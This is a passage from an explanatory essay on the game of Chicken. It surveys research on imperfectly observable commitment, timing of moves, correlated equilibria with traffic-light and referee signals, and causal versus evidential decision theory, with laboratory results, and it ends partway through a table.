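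Column is certain that Row swerves. If the lookout reports "Swerve", she goes Straight and gets 1. If the lookout reports "Straight", she concludes that the report is one of the 1% that are wrong, because she had no doubt about Row, and she still goes Straight.

Row knows that Column will go Straight whatever the lookout says, so he cannot influence her. He gets −1 by swerving and −10 by going Straight, so he swerves and loses, even though he moved first. Neither driver can gain by changing strategy alone.

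With a perfect view, this equilibrium rested on a threat that Column wouldn't carry out, because she would swerve if she saw Row going Straight. With noise, she can see Row going Straight and rationally disbelieve it. She never knows that she is about to crash, so backward induction can't rule out the equilibrium.

The argument extends to any pure equilibrium with this kind of noise. If the leader always takes the same action, the follower already knows it and has no use for the signal. If she ignores the signal, the leader might as well be moving at the same time as her. The pure equilibria therefore lead to the same outcomes as those of the simultaneous game. For the two firms, the only such outcome is Medium for both, which gives the leader 4 instead of 6. In Chicken, one of the equilibria has Row going Straight and Column always swerving, so the leader can keep his advantage, but it is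 no longer guaranteed.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's claim depends on leaving out mixed equilibria. They show that when the noise is small, his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. In the example of the two firms, with a 1% error rate, the leader chooses Large 99% of the time. After a report of "Large", the follower is almost sure that it is true and chooses Small. A report of "Medium" is equally likely to be a true report of the rare Medium or a false report of the common Large, so she is indifferent. She can then choose Medium 34% of the time, which keeps the leader indifferent between Large and Medium. He expects about 5.99, almost the full 6.

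In Chicken the leader doesn't need this reply, because his favourite outcome is already a pure equilibrium. He needs a reason to expect that equilibrium rather than the other one, and a partial reason is that it allows the follower more doubt. Column should swerve if she thinks the chance of Row going Straight is above 10%. With a 1% error rate, she should ignore a report of "Straight" only if she thought beforehand that this chance was below about 1 in 900. If she thought it was even 1%, the report would raise it to 50%. In the equilibrium that favours Row, she should ignore a report of "Swerve" as long as she thought beforehand that he was at least 92% likely to go Straight. The equilibrium in which the leader loses therefore requires a follower with almost no doubt, and the smaller the error rate, the less doubt she can have.

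Row has less room for doubt about whether Column listens to the lookout at all. Suppose she either does the opposite of what the lookout reports or always goes Straight. Going Straight is then worth the risk for Row only if he is at least 83% sure that she responds to the lookout. A follower with a reputation for stubbornness could therefore win even if the lookout is nearly perfect, much as Kahn's drunk driver wins by showing that he isn't looking.

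Later work has mostly defended the first-mover advantage. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, agree that a pure equilibrium of the game with perfect observation may not survive a little noise. But they prove that, outside special cases, at least one outcome that backward induction allows without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome with it. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the second mover pay for a more precise signal about the first mover's action. The contest then has a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment, and in equilibria of this type the first mover earns more than he would if his action were simply visible.

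*Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested Bagwell's prediction on people, using four versions of a game similar to his own example, each with a different quality of signal. The behavior of experienced players did not support the prediction. That fits the calculation about doubt, since real followers are rarely so sure of the leader's action that they would ignore a good signal.

### Choosing when to move

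If leading is so valuable, both drivers will want to lead. In 1990 the economists Hamilton and Slutsky analysed two games in which players choose when to move as well as what to do.

In the first, each player announces whether she will move early or late and has to keep to it. If one chooses Early and the other Late, the late player sees the early one's move. If both choose the same period, they move simultaneously. Suppose two drivers play this version and expect the mixed equilibrium whenever they move together:

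| | Column: Early | Column: Late |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Early** | −0.1, −0.1 | 1, −1 |
| **Row: Late** | −1, 1 | −0.1, −0.1 |

Early is the better choice for each driver whatever the other does, because it gives −0.1 instead of −1 if the other chooses Early, and 1 instead of −0.1 if the other doesn't. Both therefore choose Early, which returns them to the simultaneous game with an expected payoff of −0.1 each. With the high prize, both again choose Early and expect −0.25 each, although they would average 1 each if they tossed a coin to decide who moves first.

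In the second version, a player who moves early commits to an action without knowing whether the other is doing the same. A driver can go Straight at once, or wait and see. (She could also swerve at once, but waiting is never worse for her.) If both wait, they play the simultaneous game. The payoffs are:

| | Column: Straight now | Column: Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Straight now** | −10, −10 | 1, −1 |
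| **Row: Wait** | −1, 1 | −0.1, −0.1 |

This is Chicken again, with waiting in place of swerving. In each of its two pure equilibria, one driver leads and the other waits, but the table doesn't determine which driver leads. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes Straight at once about 10.9% of the time. The chance of a crash at that stage is 1.2%, and if both wait, they still face the 1% risk of the ordinary game. In total, they crash almost 2% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of about −0.2. The extra chance to commit therefore doubles each driver's expected loss.

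*Endogenous timing in duopoly* (Fonseca, Müller and Normann, 2005) tested the first version with subjects who played competing firms. Each firm announced which of two periods it would produce in, and the firms then produced in the announced order. In theory both should choose the first period, but a substantial proportion of subjects chose the second. The test is only loosely relevant to Chicken, because two firms that both produce too much just earn less, while two drivers who both go Straight crash.

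### Moving first unseen

On the standard account, the driver with the sealed envelope gains nothing by choosing first, but several experiments suggest that the order still affects how people play.

The best-known game for these experiments is Battle of the Sexes. Like Chicken, it has two pure equilibria, and each player prefers a different one. Unlike in Chicken, both players get nothing if both give way. *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1993) uses a version in which, if exactly one player gives way, that player gets 200 and the other gets 600. In the mixed equilibrium, each gives way a quarter of the time and expects 150, which is less than even the player who gives way gets in a pure equilibrium.

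In one of their games, Cooper and colleagues let one player take a guaranteed payment instead of playing. A player who turns down more than 200 must be hoping for 600, so the other player should give way if she follows this reasoning. Cooper and colleagues found only limited support for this kind of inference from an earlier choice, which is called forward induction. The outside option changed how people played, but the researchers attribute part of the effect to the asymmetry between the players, which made one equilibrium stand out. They also had one player move first without the other seeing the choice, and here too the order of moves served as a cue to which equilibrium to play.

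Amnon Rapoport (1997), in *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form*, reports three experiments in which players knew the order of play but not what earlier players had done. (He is not the Anatol Rapoport who studied Chicken in the 1960s.)

The test closest to Battle of the Sexes used 36 students at Baylor University in groups of three. Each student chose a, b or c. If all three chose the same letter, one got $10, another $6 and the third $2. Otherwise, all three got nothing. Each letter favoured a different player. Rapoport changed the groups at random from trial to trial, so nobody could build a reputation. On 20 of the 60 trials, he told the players who would choose first, second and third.

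If the order had no effect, the students would have chosen the first player's favourite letter a third of the time. They chose it 61.4% of the time in the first ten of these trials and 64.2% in the second ten. Second and third players chose it almost as often (62.9% and 59.2%) as first players did (66.3%). Individuals differed a great deal. Fourteen of the 36 chose it on at least 17 of the 20 trials, while others seem to have ignored the order. Three players who each independently chose it 63% of the time would all choose it on only a quarter of trials, so the cue helped a lot but fell far short of solving the problem. Rapoport compares these figures with chance and doesn't report how the same students played without an order, which would have been a better comparison.

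Another of his experiments is closer to Chicken. Forty-five students at the University of Haifa, in groups of five, each requested units from a common pool without knowing its exact size. If the requests added up to more than the pool, everyone got nothing. A large request is like going Straight, because it succeeds only if others hold back. The first player in the order requested 139 units on average and the fifth 102, although none of them could see earlier requests. In a previous study where players could see them, the average fell from 172 for the first player to 102 for the fifth. When the players knew that the pool held exactly 500 units, the order had no statistically significant effect.

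The effect was weaker in the third experiment, with 70 students at the Technion in Haifa. Each had to decide whether to give up some money for a prize that all seven members of a group would receive if at least four gave. With visible moves, the first three should refuse and leave the last four to pay. With hidden moves, 14.6% of players in first position and 39.6% of those in last position contributed. When Rapoport moved the same people from one end of the order to the other, about 28% changed their decision in the predicted direction, and most didn't change it.

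Rapoport offers two explanations. The order of moves may be a cue that helps players settle on one equilibrium, or knowing the order may lead players to form beliefs about what earlier players did. Weber, Camerer and Knez (1996), in *Timing and virtual observability in ultimatum bargaining and "weak link" coordination games*, favour the second, which they call virtual observability because later players act as if they could see the earlier moves. To separate the two explanations, they needed games in which going first doesn't single out an equilibrium that only the first player prefers. In one of their games, all the players do best if everyone makes a high effort, but each player's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. The order still affected play, though only weakly.

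Li (2007), in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, argues that this effect came from repetition. In Weber and colleagues' experiment, the groups stayed together, the same person always went first, and everyone learned the results after each round, so the others could see the first mover's previous choice but not the current one. Li reproduced the effect with students in Shanghai. In fixed groups, knowing the order raised average effort by about one level out of seven. When he reshuffled the groups after each round, effort started at 3.3 and fell to about 1.2.

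Only nine people took part in the reshuffled version, and Li doesn't report a reshuffled simultaneous version for comparison. His two-player experiment with 42 students is a better test because he reshuffled the pairs in both conditions. The students chose the safe, low-paying action 79% of the time when one moved first without the other seeing the move, and 77% when they moved together, which is no evidence that the order of moves had an effect.

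Li's results count against virtual observability more than against the order of moves as a cue. In both of his games, everybody prefers the same equilibrium, so there is no dispute for the order to settle. Players in Rapoport's letter game did have such a dispute, and the order mattered even though he reshuffled the groups. Chicken has the same kind of dispute, and it may take very little to settle it. If Column thinks that moving first, even unseen, has raised Row's chance of going Straight from 10% to 15%, her best response is to swerve every time.

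## Two drivers who see the same traffic light

Knowing who moved first can steer two drivers toward the same equilibrium, but only if both happen to take it as a hint. A traffic light coordinates them explicitly. Suppose a light always shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver is equally likely to get green each time. Both drivers know this. No law makes them obey the light, and they have the standard payoffs.

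If both drivers go straight on green and swerve on red, they play one of the two pure equilibria every time. Neither driver can gain by disobeying the light if the other obeys it.

The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced plans of this kind in 1974 and called them correlated equilibria. The drivers act on signals that may be linked, and neither gains by departing from the plan as long as the other follows it. Nash equilibria are the special cases in which the signals are independent, as when each driver in a mixed equilibrium rolls her own die.

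With the fair light, each driver expects a payoff of 0 instead of −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium, because the drivers no longer crash. With the high-prize payoffs, each expects 1 instead of −0.25. Slightly more than half of that gain comes from avoiding crashes, and the rest comes from the 56% of meetings in which both drivers would otherwise have swerved and neither would have won the prize.

### When to obey

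A light could also show both drivers the same colour. A driver should then ask how likely it is that the other has red, given the colour she sees herself. Call that probability s, and suppose that the other driver obeys. With the standard payoffs she expects:

- Swerve: −(1 − s)
- Straight: s − 10(1 − s)

Swerving is at least as good if s is at most 0.9, and going Straight is at least as good if s is at least 0.9. So she should obey a red light if there is at most a 90% chance that the other driver also has red, and a green light only if there is at least a 90% chance that he has red. With the high-prize payoffs, going Straight pays 3s − 10(1 − s) and the threshold is 0.75. These thresholds equal the probabilities of swerving in the two mixed equilibria, because a driver is indifferent at the same value of s whatever the source of her uncertainty.

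The same conditions can be written in terms of how the light works. Let GR be the probability that Row sees green and Column red, and define GG, RG and RR in the same way, with Row's colour first. With the standard payoffs, both drivers should obey if:

- RR ≤ 9 × RG (Row on red)
- GR ≥ 9 × GG (Row on green)
- RR ≤ 9 × GR (Column on red)
- RG ≥ 9 × GG (Column on green)

With the high-prize payoffs, 3 replaces 9 throughout. Any light that meets all four obedience conditions gives a correlated equilibrium, but some of these lights are bad. A light that always favours Row meets them, because Column would still rather lose 1 than 10. So does a faulty light that shows green to both drivers one time in 19 and otherwise favours each equally often. A driver who sees green then has a 10% chance of meeting another green, which is just low enough for her to go. Each driver expects about −0.53, roughly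 five times the loss in the mixed equilibrium.

A traffic light does not help in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, notes that a player does better by defecting whatever the signal suggests. If the payoff for swerving alone were −11 instead of −1, both drivers would ignore red lights.

### Three cards and a referee

With the standard payoffs, a winner and a loser get 0 between them, and so do two drivers who both swerve, so no light can beat the fair one on average. With the high prize, showing red to both would only waste the prize. But in some games of Chicken the drivers do best in total when both swerve, and then private advice can beat a public coin. Aumann's example has these payoffs:

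| | Column: Swerve | Column: Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row: Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes Straight a third of the time and has an expected payoff of 4⅔. If a public coin flip determines who goes Straight, each driver averages 4½, which is slightly worse.

Now suppose a referee has three cards. On one, Row goes Straight and Column swerves, on another the roles are reversed, and on the third both swerve. He draws one at random and gives each driver only her own instruction. A driver whose instruction is Straight knows that the other's is Swerve, so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. If her instruction is Swerve, the other's is equally likely to be Swerve or Straight. She expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by swerving and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by going Straight, so she obeys in this case too. Before the draw, each driver expects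 (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5.

The advice has to be private. If both drivers could see the third card, each would expect the other to swerve and would go Straight himself to get the 7. The referee can raise each driver's average payoff to 5.25 by drawing the third card half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A driver told to swerve is then exactly indifferent between swerving and going Straight, so if the referee drew the third card any more often, the driver would disobey.

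### Signals that nobody installed

Aumann's 1987 paper makes a larger claim, that players can be in a correlated equilibrium without any referee. Each driver knows things the other doesn't, such as her own mood or what she has heard about drivers on this road. Suppose they started with the same probabilities for everything, including what each of them would do, and now differ only because they have learned different things. Aumann proved that if each driver always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given her information, the overall pattern of their choices is a correlated equilibrium, even though neither randomises on purpose.

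Unlike the later theorem of Aumann and Brandenburger, this one doesn't require either driver to know what the other believes. Its conclusion is also weaker, since the pattern could be any correlated equilibrium, including the one with the faulty light. The theorem depends heavily on the drivers sharing the same starting probabilities. If each driver is certain that the other will swerve, it is rational for both to go Straight, and they crash every time. No common set of starting probabilities allows this. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, cite the economist Faruk Gul's objection that common priors are hard to justify unless some earlier stage of the game explains how the players came to have them.

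A visible difference between the players is a simpler kind of signal. John Maynard Smith described a strategy for the Hawk-Dove game in which an animal plays Hawk if it reached the territory first and Dove if it came second. He called it "bourgeois" because it respects property. With the standard payoffs, and if each animal is the owner half the time, bourgeois animals average 0 against each other because they never fight. Against them, an animal that always goes Straight averages −4.5, one that always swerves −0.5, and one that goes Straight 10% of the time −0.9. Natural selection therefore removes all three strategies from a bourgeois population.

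Ownership coordinates the two sides here as the traffic light does, even if the owner is no stronger and values the territory no more than the intruder does. The opposite rule, under which the newcomer always wins, gives the same payoffs and is just as stable. Either rule works as long as both sides can see which of them is the owner and both follow the same rule.

In many countries, a driver at an unmarked crossing must give way to traffic from the right. This works when two cars meet at right angles, because only one driver has the other on her right. It doesn't help on Russell's road, where two drivers who meet head-on see the same thing. They could use compass directions instead and let northbound cars go Straight. Exact copies with identical views couldn't do this, because nothing would distinguish one from the other. In a laboratory experiment by Oprea and colleagues, two fixed groups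 of students moved towards an arrangement like the compass rule.

A fixed label can be less fair than a traffic light. If northbound drivers always win, a driver who always travels south loses every time. Under the obedience conditions she should still swerve, but people may disagree. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) report the effect of such inequality in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated-equilibrium recommendations*.

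### Do people follow the advice?

Duffy and Feltovich tested four devices on 192 subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. If both players swerved, each got $7. If only one swerved, that player got $3 and the other got $9. A crash paid nothing. In the mixed equilibrium of this game, each player goes Straight 40% of the time and expects $5.40. Subjects changed opponents from round to round and played 20 rounds with advice and 20 without. The instructions gave the probabilities behind the advice and made clear that following it was optional.

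The first device in the table works like the fair light and the second like the three cards. The third is a faulty light that sometimes sends both players Straight but still meets the obedience conditions. The fourth doesn't meet them, because it advises both players to swerve so often that a player told to swerve should go Straight. The "By chance" column gives the share of advice that players' moves would match if they ignored it and played the mixed equilibrium.

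| Device | Both Straight | One of each | Both Swerve | Payoff if all obey | Followed | By chance | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair light | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Three cards | 0% | 67% | 33% | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Faulty light | 20% | 80% | 0% | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Too much swerving | 0% | 20% | 80% | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

Without advice, subjects crashed 15.9% of the time and had an average payoff of 5.39. The fair light reduced crashes to 11.3%. The good devices changed behaviour, but the differences in average payoff between the four devices were not statistically significant.

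Subjects learned to ignore the fourth device even though it offered the highest potential payoff, which is the best evidence that they weren't just trying to please the experimenters.

The faulty light is more puzzling, because obeying it is a best response if the other player obeys. But the other player often didn't, and going Straight is a best response only if the other player swerves at least 60% of the time. Given how often subjects followed each kind of advice from this device, a player advised to go Straight faced an opponent who swerved about 59.5% of the time, so she had practically nothing to gain by obeying. This fits Duffy and Feltovich's finding that following that advice had no clear effect on earnings. They also mention a referee's simpler explanation, that the two successful devices involve only probabilities of 0, ½ and 1, while the other two require subjects to reason with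 thirds and ninths.

An earlier experiment points to the same doubt about the other player. In *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) gave subjects private advice that would have paid more than a public coin if everyone had followed it. Subjects were reluctant to follow some of it, although Duffy and Feltovich put the overall rate of following at about 80% and think Cason and Sharma were too pessimistic. When the opponents were robots that always followed the advice, the human subjects followed it too. They did so even when another person received the robot's earnings, so their earlier disobedience probably didn't come from concern for how the other player fared. Cason and Sharma conclude that subjects had disobeyed because they didn't know what the other player expected.

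These experiments used devices with different payoffs, which makes it hard to compare a public light with private cards. In *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) chose a game in which both devices give each player 14 on average if everyone obeys. Players get 2 each if they crash and 14 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 11 and the other gets 17. Forty-eight subjects used each device for 20 rounds.

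| Advice | Fair light: followed | Cost of disobeying | Three cards: followed | Cost of disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 88% | 9 | 75% | 3 |
| Straight | 69% | 3 | 65% | 3 |

(The cost is what a player expects to lose by disobeying if the other player obeys.)

The devices differed significantly only in how often subjects followed advice to swerve. That makes sense, because running a red light means driving into someone who has green, while a player who ignores a private instruction to swerve may still avoid a crash.

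The many subjects who swerved on a green light are harder to explain. Going Straight would have earned them about 1.5 more on average, even counting the opponents who ignored a red light. Bone and colleagues suggest that swerving looks almost safe because it never pays less than 11, and that some players dislike unequal results and hope both will swerve.

### What the signal has to do

With the standard payoffs, the 90% limit means a driver needs very little trust in the light to obey red but a great deal to obey green. The 88% in Bone and colleagues' experiment would be too low for a driver on green, though it would be enough with the high prize, where the limit is 75%. Real drivers would presumably take a red light more seriously than students who stood to lose a few points. Still, if Column heard a rumour that the light was faulty, or that Row had bribed the technician, it would take a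 much smaller loss of trust to make her swerve on green than to make her go Straight on red.

The drivers also have to agree on what the colours mean. The light would work equally well if both took red to mean Straight and green to mean Swerve. But if Row uses the ordinary meanings and Column the reverse, both swerve when Row has red and both go Straight when Row has green. They crash half the time, and each expects a payoff of −5, fifty times the loss in the mixed equilibrium.

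Drivers can also ignore the light. If Row ignores the colours and goes Straight 10% of the time, Column gains nothing by paying attention to them, so the old mixed equilibrium is still an equilibrium. *Coordination via correlation*, an experimental study of the Battle of the Sexes, notes that a correlating device offers better equilibria but also gives players more equilibria to choose among. Two programs that read each other's source code may be able to produce the lottery themselves, but drivers need a random signal that both trust.

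Duffy and Feltovich helped their subjects understand the messages by naming an action on the screen and calling it recommended. They wonder what would have happened if the messages had been symbols such as "@" and "&", with no obvious link to either action. They cite experiments by Blume and colleagues on other games, in which messages that meant nothing at first typically acquired a meaning as people kept playing. Two drivers who meet only once couldn't learn a meaning this way, so they would already need to know what the signal meant.

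## A driver whose opponent can foresee her choice

Suppose the drivers have no shared signal, but Row has watched Column drive for years and always foresees what she will do, and she knows this. (If she were a computer program, he could run a copy of her beforehand, a possibility that Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explore in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*.) Column can't see what Row has done, and her choice comes too late to influence his forecast.

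If Row can foresee Column's choice in Chicken, his obvious response is to do the opposite. Column would then gain from being the kind of driver who goes Straight, because Row would foresee it and swerve. But under CDT she can't go Straight in order to make him swerve, since her choice doesn't cause his forecast. She can only estimate what he foresaw. If she thinks she will go Straight with probability r, she should expect Row to swerve with probability r. As at the traffic light, going Straight is better only if the other driver is more than 90% likely to swerve, so r must be above 90%. If she starts with r at 50%, she ends up swerving, and if she starts at 95%, she goes Straight and wins. In both cases, the more confident she becomes that she will choose an act, the better it looks to her.

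The reverse happens if Row does whatever he foresees Column doing, perhaps to make sure that nobody profits by going Straight against him. If Column is leaning towards going Straight with probability r, she should now expect him to go Straight with probability r too. With the standard payoffs, going Straight is then worth 1 − 11r to her and swerving is worth −r. As with the two strangers, these are equal when r is 10%. Swerving looks better to her when r is higher than that and going Straight looks better when it is lower, so her deliberation can settle only at 10%.

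### Death in Damascus

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) illustrates this kind of instability with an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised because their appointment was always in Aleppo. In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death works from an appointment book based on highly reliable predictions, and the man dies only if the book names the city he is in. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) dates versions of the story to at least the ninth century.

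Suppose survival is worth 10 to the man and death 0. If he thinks he will stay in Damascus with probability d, he also gives probability d to Death waiting there. Aleppo is then worth 10d and Damascus 10(1 − d), so whichever city he thinks he is more likely to choose looks worse, and his deliberation can settle only at d = 50%. If travelling to Aleppo lowers his payoff by 1, it settles at d = 55% instead.

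The man dies wherever he goes if the book is as good as he thinks, but Column's outcome depends on her choice. If she swerves, Row swerves too and both get 0, and if she goes Straight, they crash. Under EDT she would therefore swerve, as she would against an exact copy. But once she has decided to swerve, CDT gives her a reason to reconsider, because she then expects Row to swerve and could get 1 by going Straight.

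### Choices that survive being made

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for this kind of trouble. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best supposing the agent has finally decided on it. Arntzenius (2008) recounts in *No Regrets* that Jeffrey used the test to defend EDT in Newcomb's problem. In Arntzenius's version of that problem, one box holds $1 for certain, and a reliable predictor has put $10 in a second box only if he foresaw that the agent would take the second box alone. EDT favours taking only the second box, since people who do so usually find the $10. But an agent who had decided on this would expect the $10 to be there and would do better to take the dollar as well. Taking both boxes passes the test, and CDT also recommends it.

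Ellery Eells defended EDT in a related way. He argued that an agent who knows the beliefs and desires that push her towards an act may learn nothing more about the world from the act itself.

When Row does the opposite of what he foresees, both Straight and Swerve are ratifiable for Column. When he does the same, neither is, because the best response to either act is the other one. But suppose Column lets a random device choose, with a 10% chance of Straight, and Row foresees this and uses a device with the same odds. She then expects −0.1 from Straight, Swerve or the device, so using the device is ratifiable. William Harper, who told the Damascus story with Gibbard, observed in 1986 that a 50–50 mixture of the two cities is ratifiable for the traveller although neither city is.

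### Deliberation in small steps

In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), the philosopher Brian Skyrms worked out how a deliberator might reach a resting point. At each round, the agent calculates what each act is worth given her current beliefs and compares it with the status quo, which is the average value of her acts weighted by how likely she is to perform them. She then becomes somewhat more inclined towards acts that are worth more than the status quo, and revises her beliefs about the world to match. Skyrms says that such a rule "seeks the good". Pacuit writes in *Models of Strategic Reasoning* that all such rules have the same resting points, although they may approach them differently.

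Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, gives a simple example of such a rule. Measure payoffs on a scale where the worst is 0, and multiply the probability of each act by its value divided by the status quo. For Chicken this means adding 10 to every payoff. Against a Row who does the same as Column, going Straight is then worth 11(1 − r), swerving 10 − r and the status quo 10(1 − r²). Her next leaning is

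r × 11(1 − r) / 10(1 − r²) = 1.1r / (1 + r).

If she starts at 50%, she moves to 36.7%, then 29.5%, and takes 23 rounds to get below 11%. If she starts at 5%, she moves to 5.2% and keeps rising towards 10%.

The same method works for two drivers without special foresight if each knows the other's starting inclination and how the other revises it. At every round, each driver works out the other's calculation and adopts the result as her belief about him. If both start at 50%, they remain identical, so each is in the position of a driver whose opponent leans exactly as she does. If Row starts at 50% and Column at 40%, they reach a different outcome. The table gives each driver's probability of going Straight.

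| Round | Equal start: each driver | Unequal start: Row | Unequal start: Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 36.7% | 40.7% | 27.8% |
| 5 | 19.9% | 31.3% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 14.5% | 34.9% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 11.3% | 55.9% | 0.04% |
| 40 | 10.2% | 89.5% | almost 0% |

When the drivers start unequal, both become more cautious at first. But Column has more to fear from Row than he has from her, so she backs off faster. In round 6 her probability of going Straight falls below 10%, and from then on Row has a reason to raise his again. He ends up going Straight and she swerves. With this rule, even a tiny initial difference eventually decides who wins, much as chance did in the experiment with two separate populations.

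As *Dynamic Deliberation* explains, Skyrms proved that, under these assumptions, two deliberators are both at rest exactly when their inclinations form a Nash equilibrium. Arntzenius admits the assumptions are strong. They solve the problem of who should yield by giving the drivers knowledge of each other's initial inclinations, which two strangers would have no way of getting.

### What to do at the resting point

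The dispute over resting points grew out of an attack on CDT. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan described several cases in which, he argued, CDT recommends something foolish. In one, which Arntzenius adapts, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to, but he doesn't want to die. He thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing looks good. But pressing would be strong evidence that he is one. Column is in much the same position if she starts only 5% inclined to go Straight and Row always makes the same choice she does. Straight is the better act given her initial beliefs, but she crashes if she acts on them.

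Arntzenius replies that a rational person finishes deliberating in equilibrium. In Johnny's equilibrium, he has roughly a one in ten chance of pressing. Such an equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many acts and situations and the revision rule has no sudden jumps. This follows from the same kind of fixed-point argument used to prove that Nash equilibria exist.

Joyce thinks that CDT already requires this deliberation, because an agent should act on her estimates only when they include all the relevant evidence freely available to her. He compares Egan's agent with a blackjack player who looks at only one of her two cards before deciding whether to take another. Column would make a similar mistake if she ignored her discovery that she is inclined to go Straight, since it is evidence about Row.

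This is a good reason for Column not to act on her first impression. But at 10% she is indifferent and still has to choose an act, and Arntzenius's theory gives her no further guidance. On his view, a mixed decision is a set of probabilities that the agent assigns to her own acts at the end of deliberation, so rationality constrains those probabilities but not the act itself. He calls this "odd, to say the least", but prefers it to the idea that she decides to randomise, because people don't have a chance device in their brains and giving them one would change the problem. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many of these cases the proposal relies on a mistaken way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's version.

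Joyce accepts that deliberation leaves the act open but denies that this is a fault. He holds that when acts are equally good, an agent may pick one for no reason, even by tossing a coin. She will regret her choice once she has made it, but he argues that her calculation has already taken the possible regrets into account. In Chicken, at the resting point, Column thinks there is a 10% chance that Row is going Straight, in which case going Straight would leave her 9 worse off than swerving. She thinks there is a 90% chance that he is swerving, in which case swerving would leave her 1 worse off than going Straight. Her expected regret is therefore 0.9 for either act.

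Here Joyce disagrees with Arntzenius, whose theory rests on the maxim that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decisions. Joyce also rejects the rule that only ratifiable acts are permissible, with an example from Anil Gupta. People inclined to smoke cigars would be slightly better off smoking cigarettes, and vice versa, but both groups would be much worse off smoking nothing. People inclined not to smoke are best off as they are. Not smoking is the only ratifiable choice, but someone who is almost certain to smoke would be crazy to choose it for that reason.

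Armendt doubts that the agent has to reach the resting point. He says that CDT's recommendations are right for her beliefs at every stage, and that deliberation isn't always worthwhile. On this view, a driver who runs out of time while leaning 20% towards Straight should swerve, and one who runs out of time at 5% should go Straight. If she can see that further thought would only lead to a tie, Armendt advises her to "just pick". Citing a 2018 chapter by Joyce, he adds that with more than two options the resting point can still rule some out.

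In Chicken, the way Column breaks a tie between her options can affect whether they are tied at all. If she knows that she breaks ties with a fair coin, she should expect to go Straight half the time, and expect Row to do the same. Swerving is then better, so the options are not tied. Her deliberation can settle only if she thinks that whatever breaks the tie will send her Straight 10% of the time. The blog post *Dicing with death* quotes Harper as saying that such an agent "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device".

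### Foreseeing the odds and foreseeing the dice

So far it hasn't mattered whether Row foresees that Column is 10% likely to go Straight or foresees her actual choice, because in both cases Column puts the chance that Row is going Straight at 10%. But which of these Row foresees greatly affects the outcome.

Suppose Column rolls a die to decide, going Straight with probability r. If Row foresees only this probability and rolls his own die with the same odds, their choices are independent. Column's wins and losses cancel out on average, so crashes alone determine her average payoff, which is −10r². If Row instead foresees the result of her roll and copies it, they crash whenever she goes Straight, and her average payoff is −10r. At the mixed-strategy equilibrium of r = 10%, her averages are −0.1 and −1, respectively. Always swerving would give her 0 in both cases.

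Joyce considers the objection that picking becomes absurd when the agent's act is nearly perfect evidence of a bad outcome. In his main example, also from Egan, a would-be assassin may have a brain lesion that makes people more likely to shoot and certain to miss. Even if almost everyone who shoots has the lesion, Joyce thinks shooting is permissible at the resting point, because almost everyone who refrains would have succeeded by shooting. He suspects that people who condemn shooting give too much weight to the status quo.

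That explanation is less convincing for a driver who faces a perfect copier. Anyone who knows that Row copies Column can predict that Column will lose 10 if she picks Straight and nothing if she picks Swerve. On Joyce's account, however, she can't use the evidence her pick provides until she has picked, when it is too late to change it.

Defenders of CDT also deny that average winnings are a fair test of a decision theory. Arntzenius describes a gambler, Mary, who follows EDT and is sure that the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If she is going to win, she would rather win $2, and if she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1. So she always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents per bet, while a follower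 of CDT ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents. The example is a fair reply to the claim that the richest agents must be the most rational, but it doesn't give Column a reason to pick Straight.

### Paying for a die

In Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014), the traveller can pay a small fee to let a coin choose the city. Death can't foresee how the coin will land, so the fee seems well worth paying: it cuts the traveller's chance of dying from near certainty to a half.

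But under CDT, paying for the coin seems to be a waste of money. If the traveller is undecided, he thinks each city gives him an even chance of survival, and the coin gives him the same chance for a fee. The same problem arises for any randomised act. CDT holds the other player's choice fixed, so the act's value is an average of the values of the acts it mixes. That average can't be higher than the best of them, so randomising is never worth paying for.

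The blog post *Dicing with death* replies that everything depends on whether Death can foresee how the traveller will break a tie. With survival worth 10, death 0 and a fee of f, it gives these average payoffs:

| Death can foresee | Traveller who follows CDT | Traveller who follows EDT |
|---|---|---|
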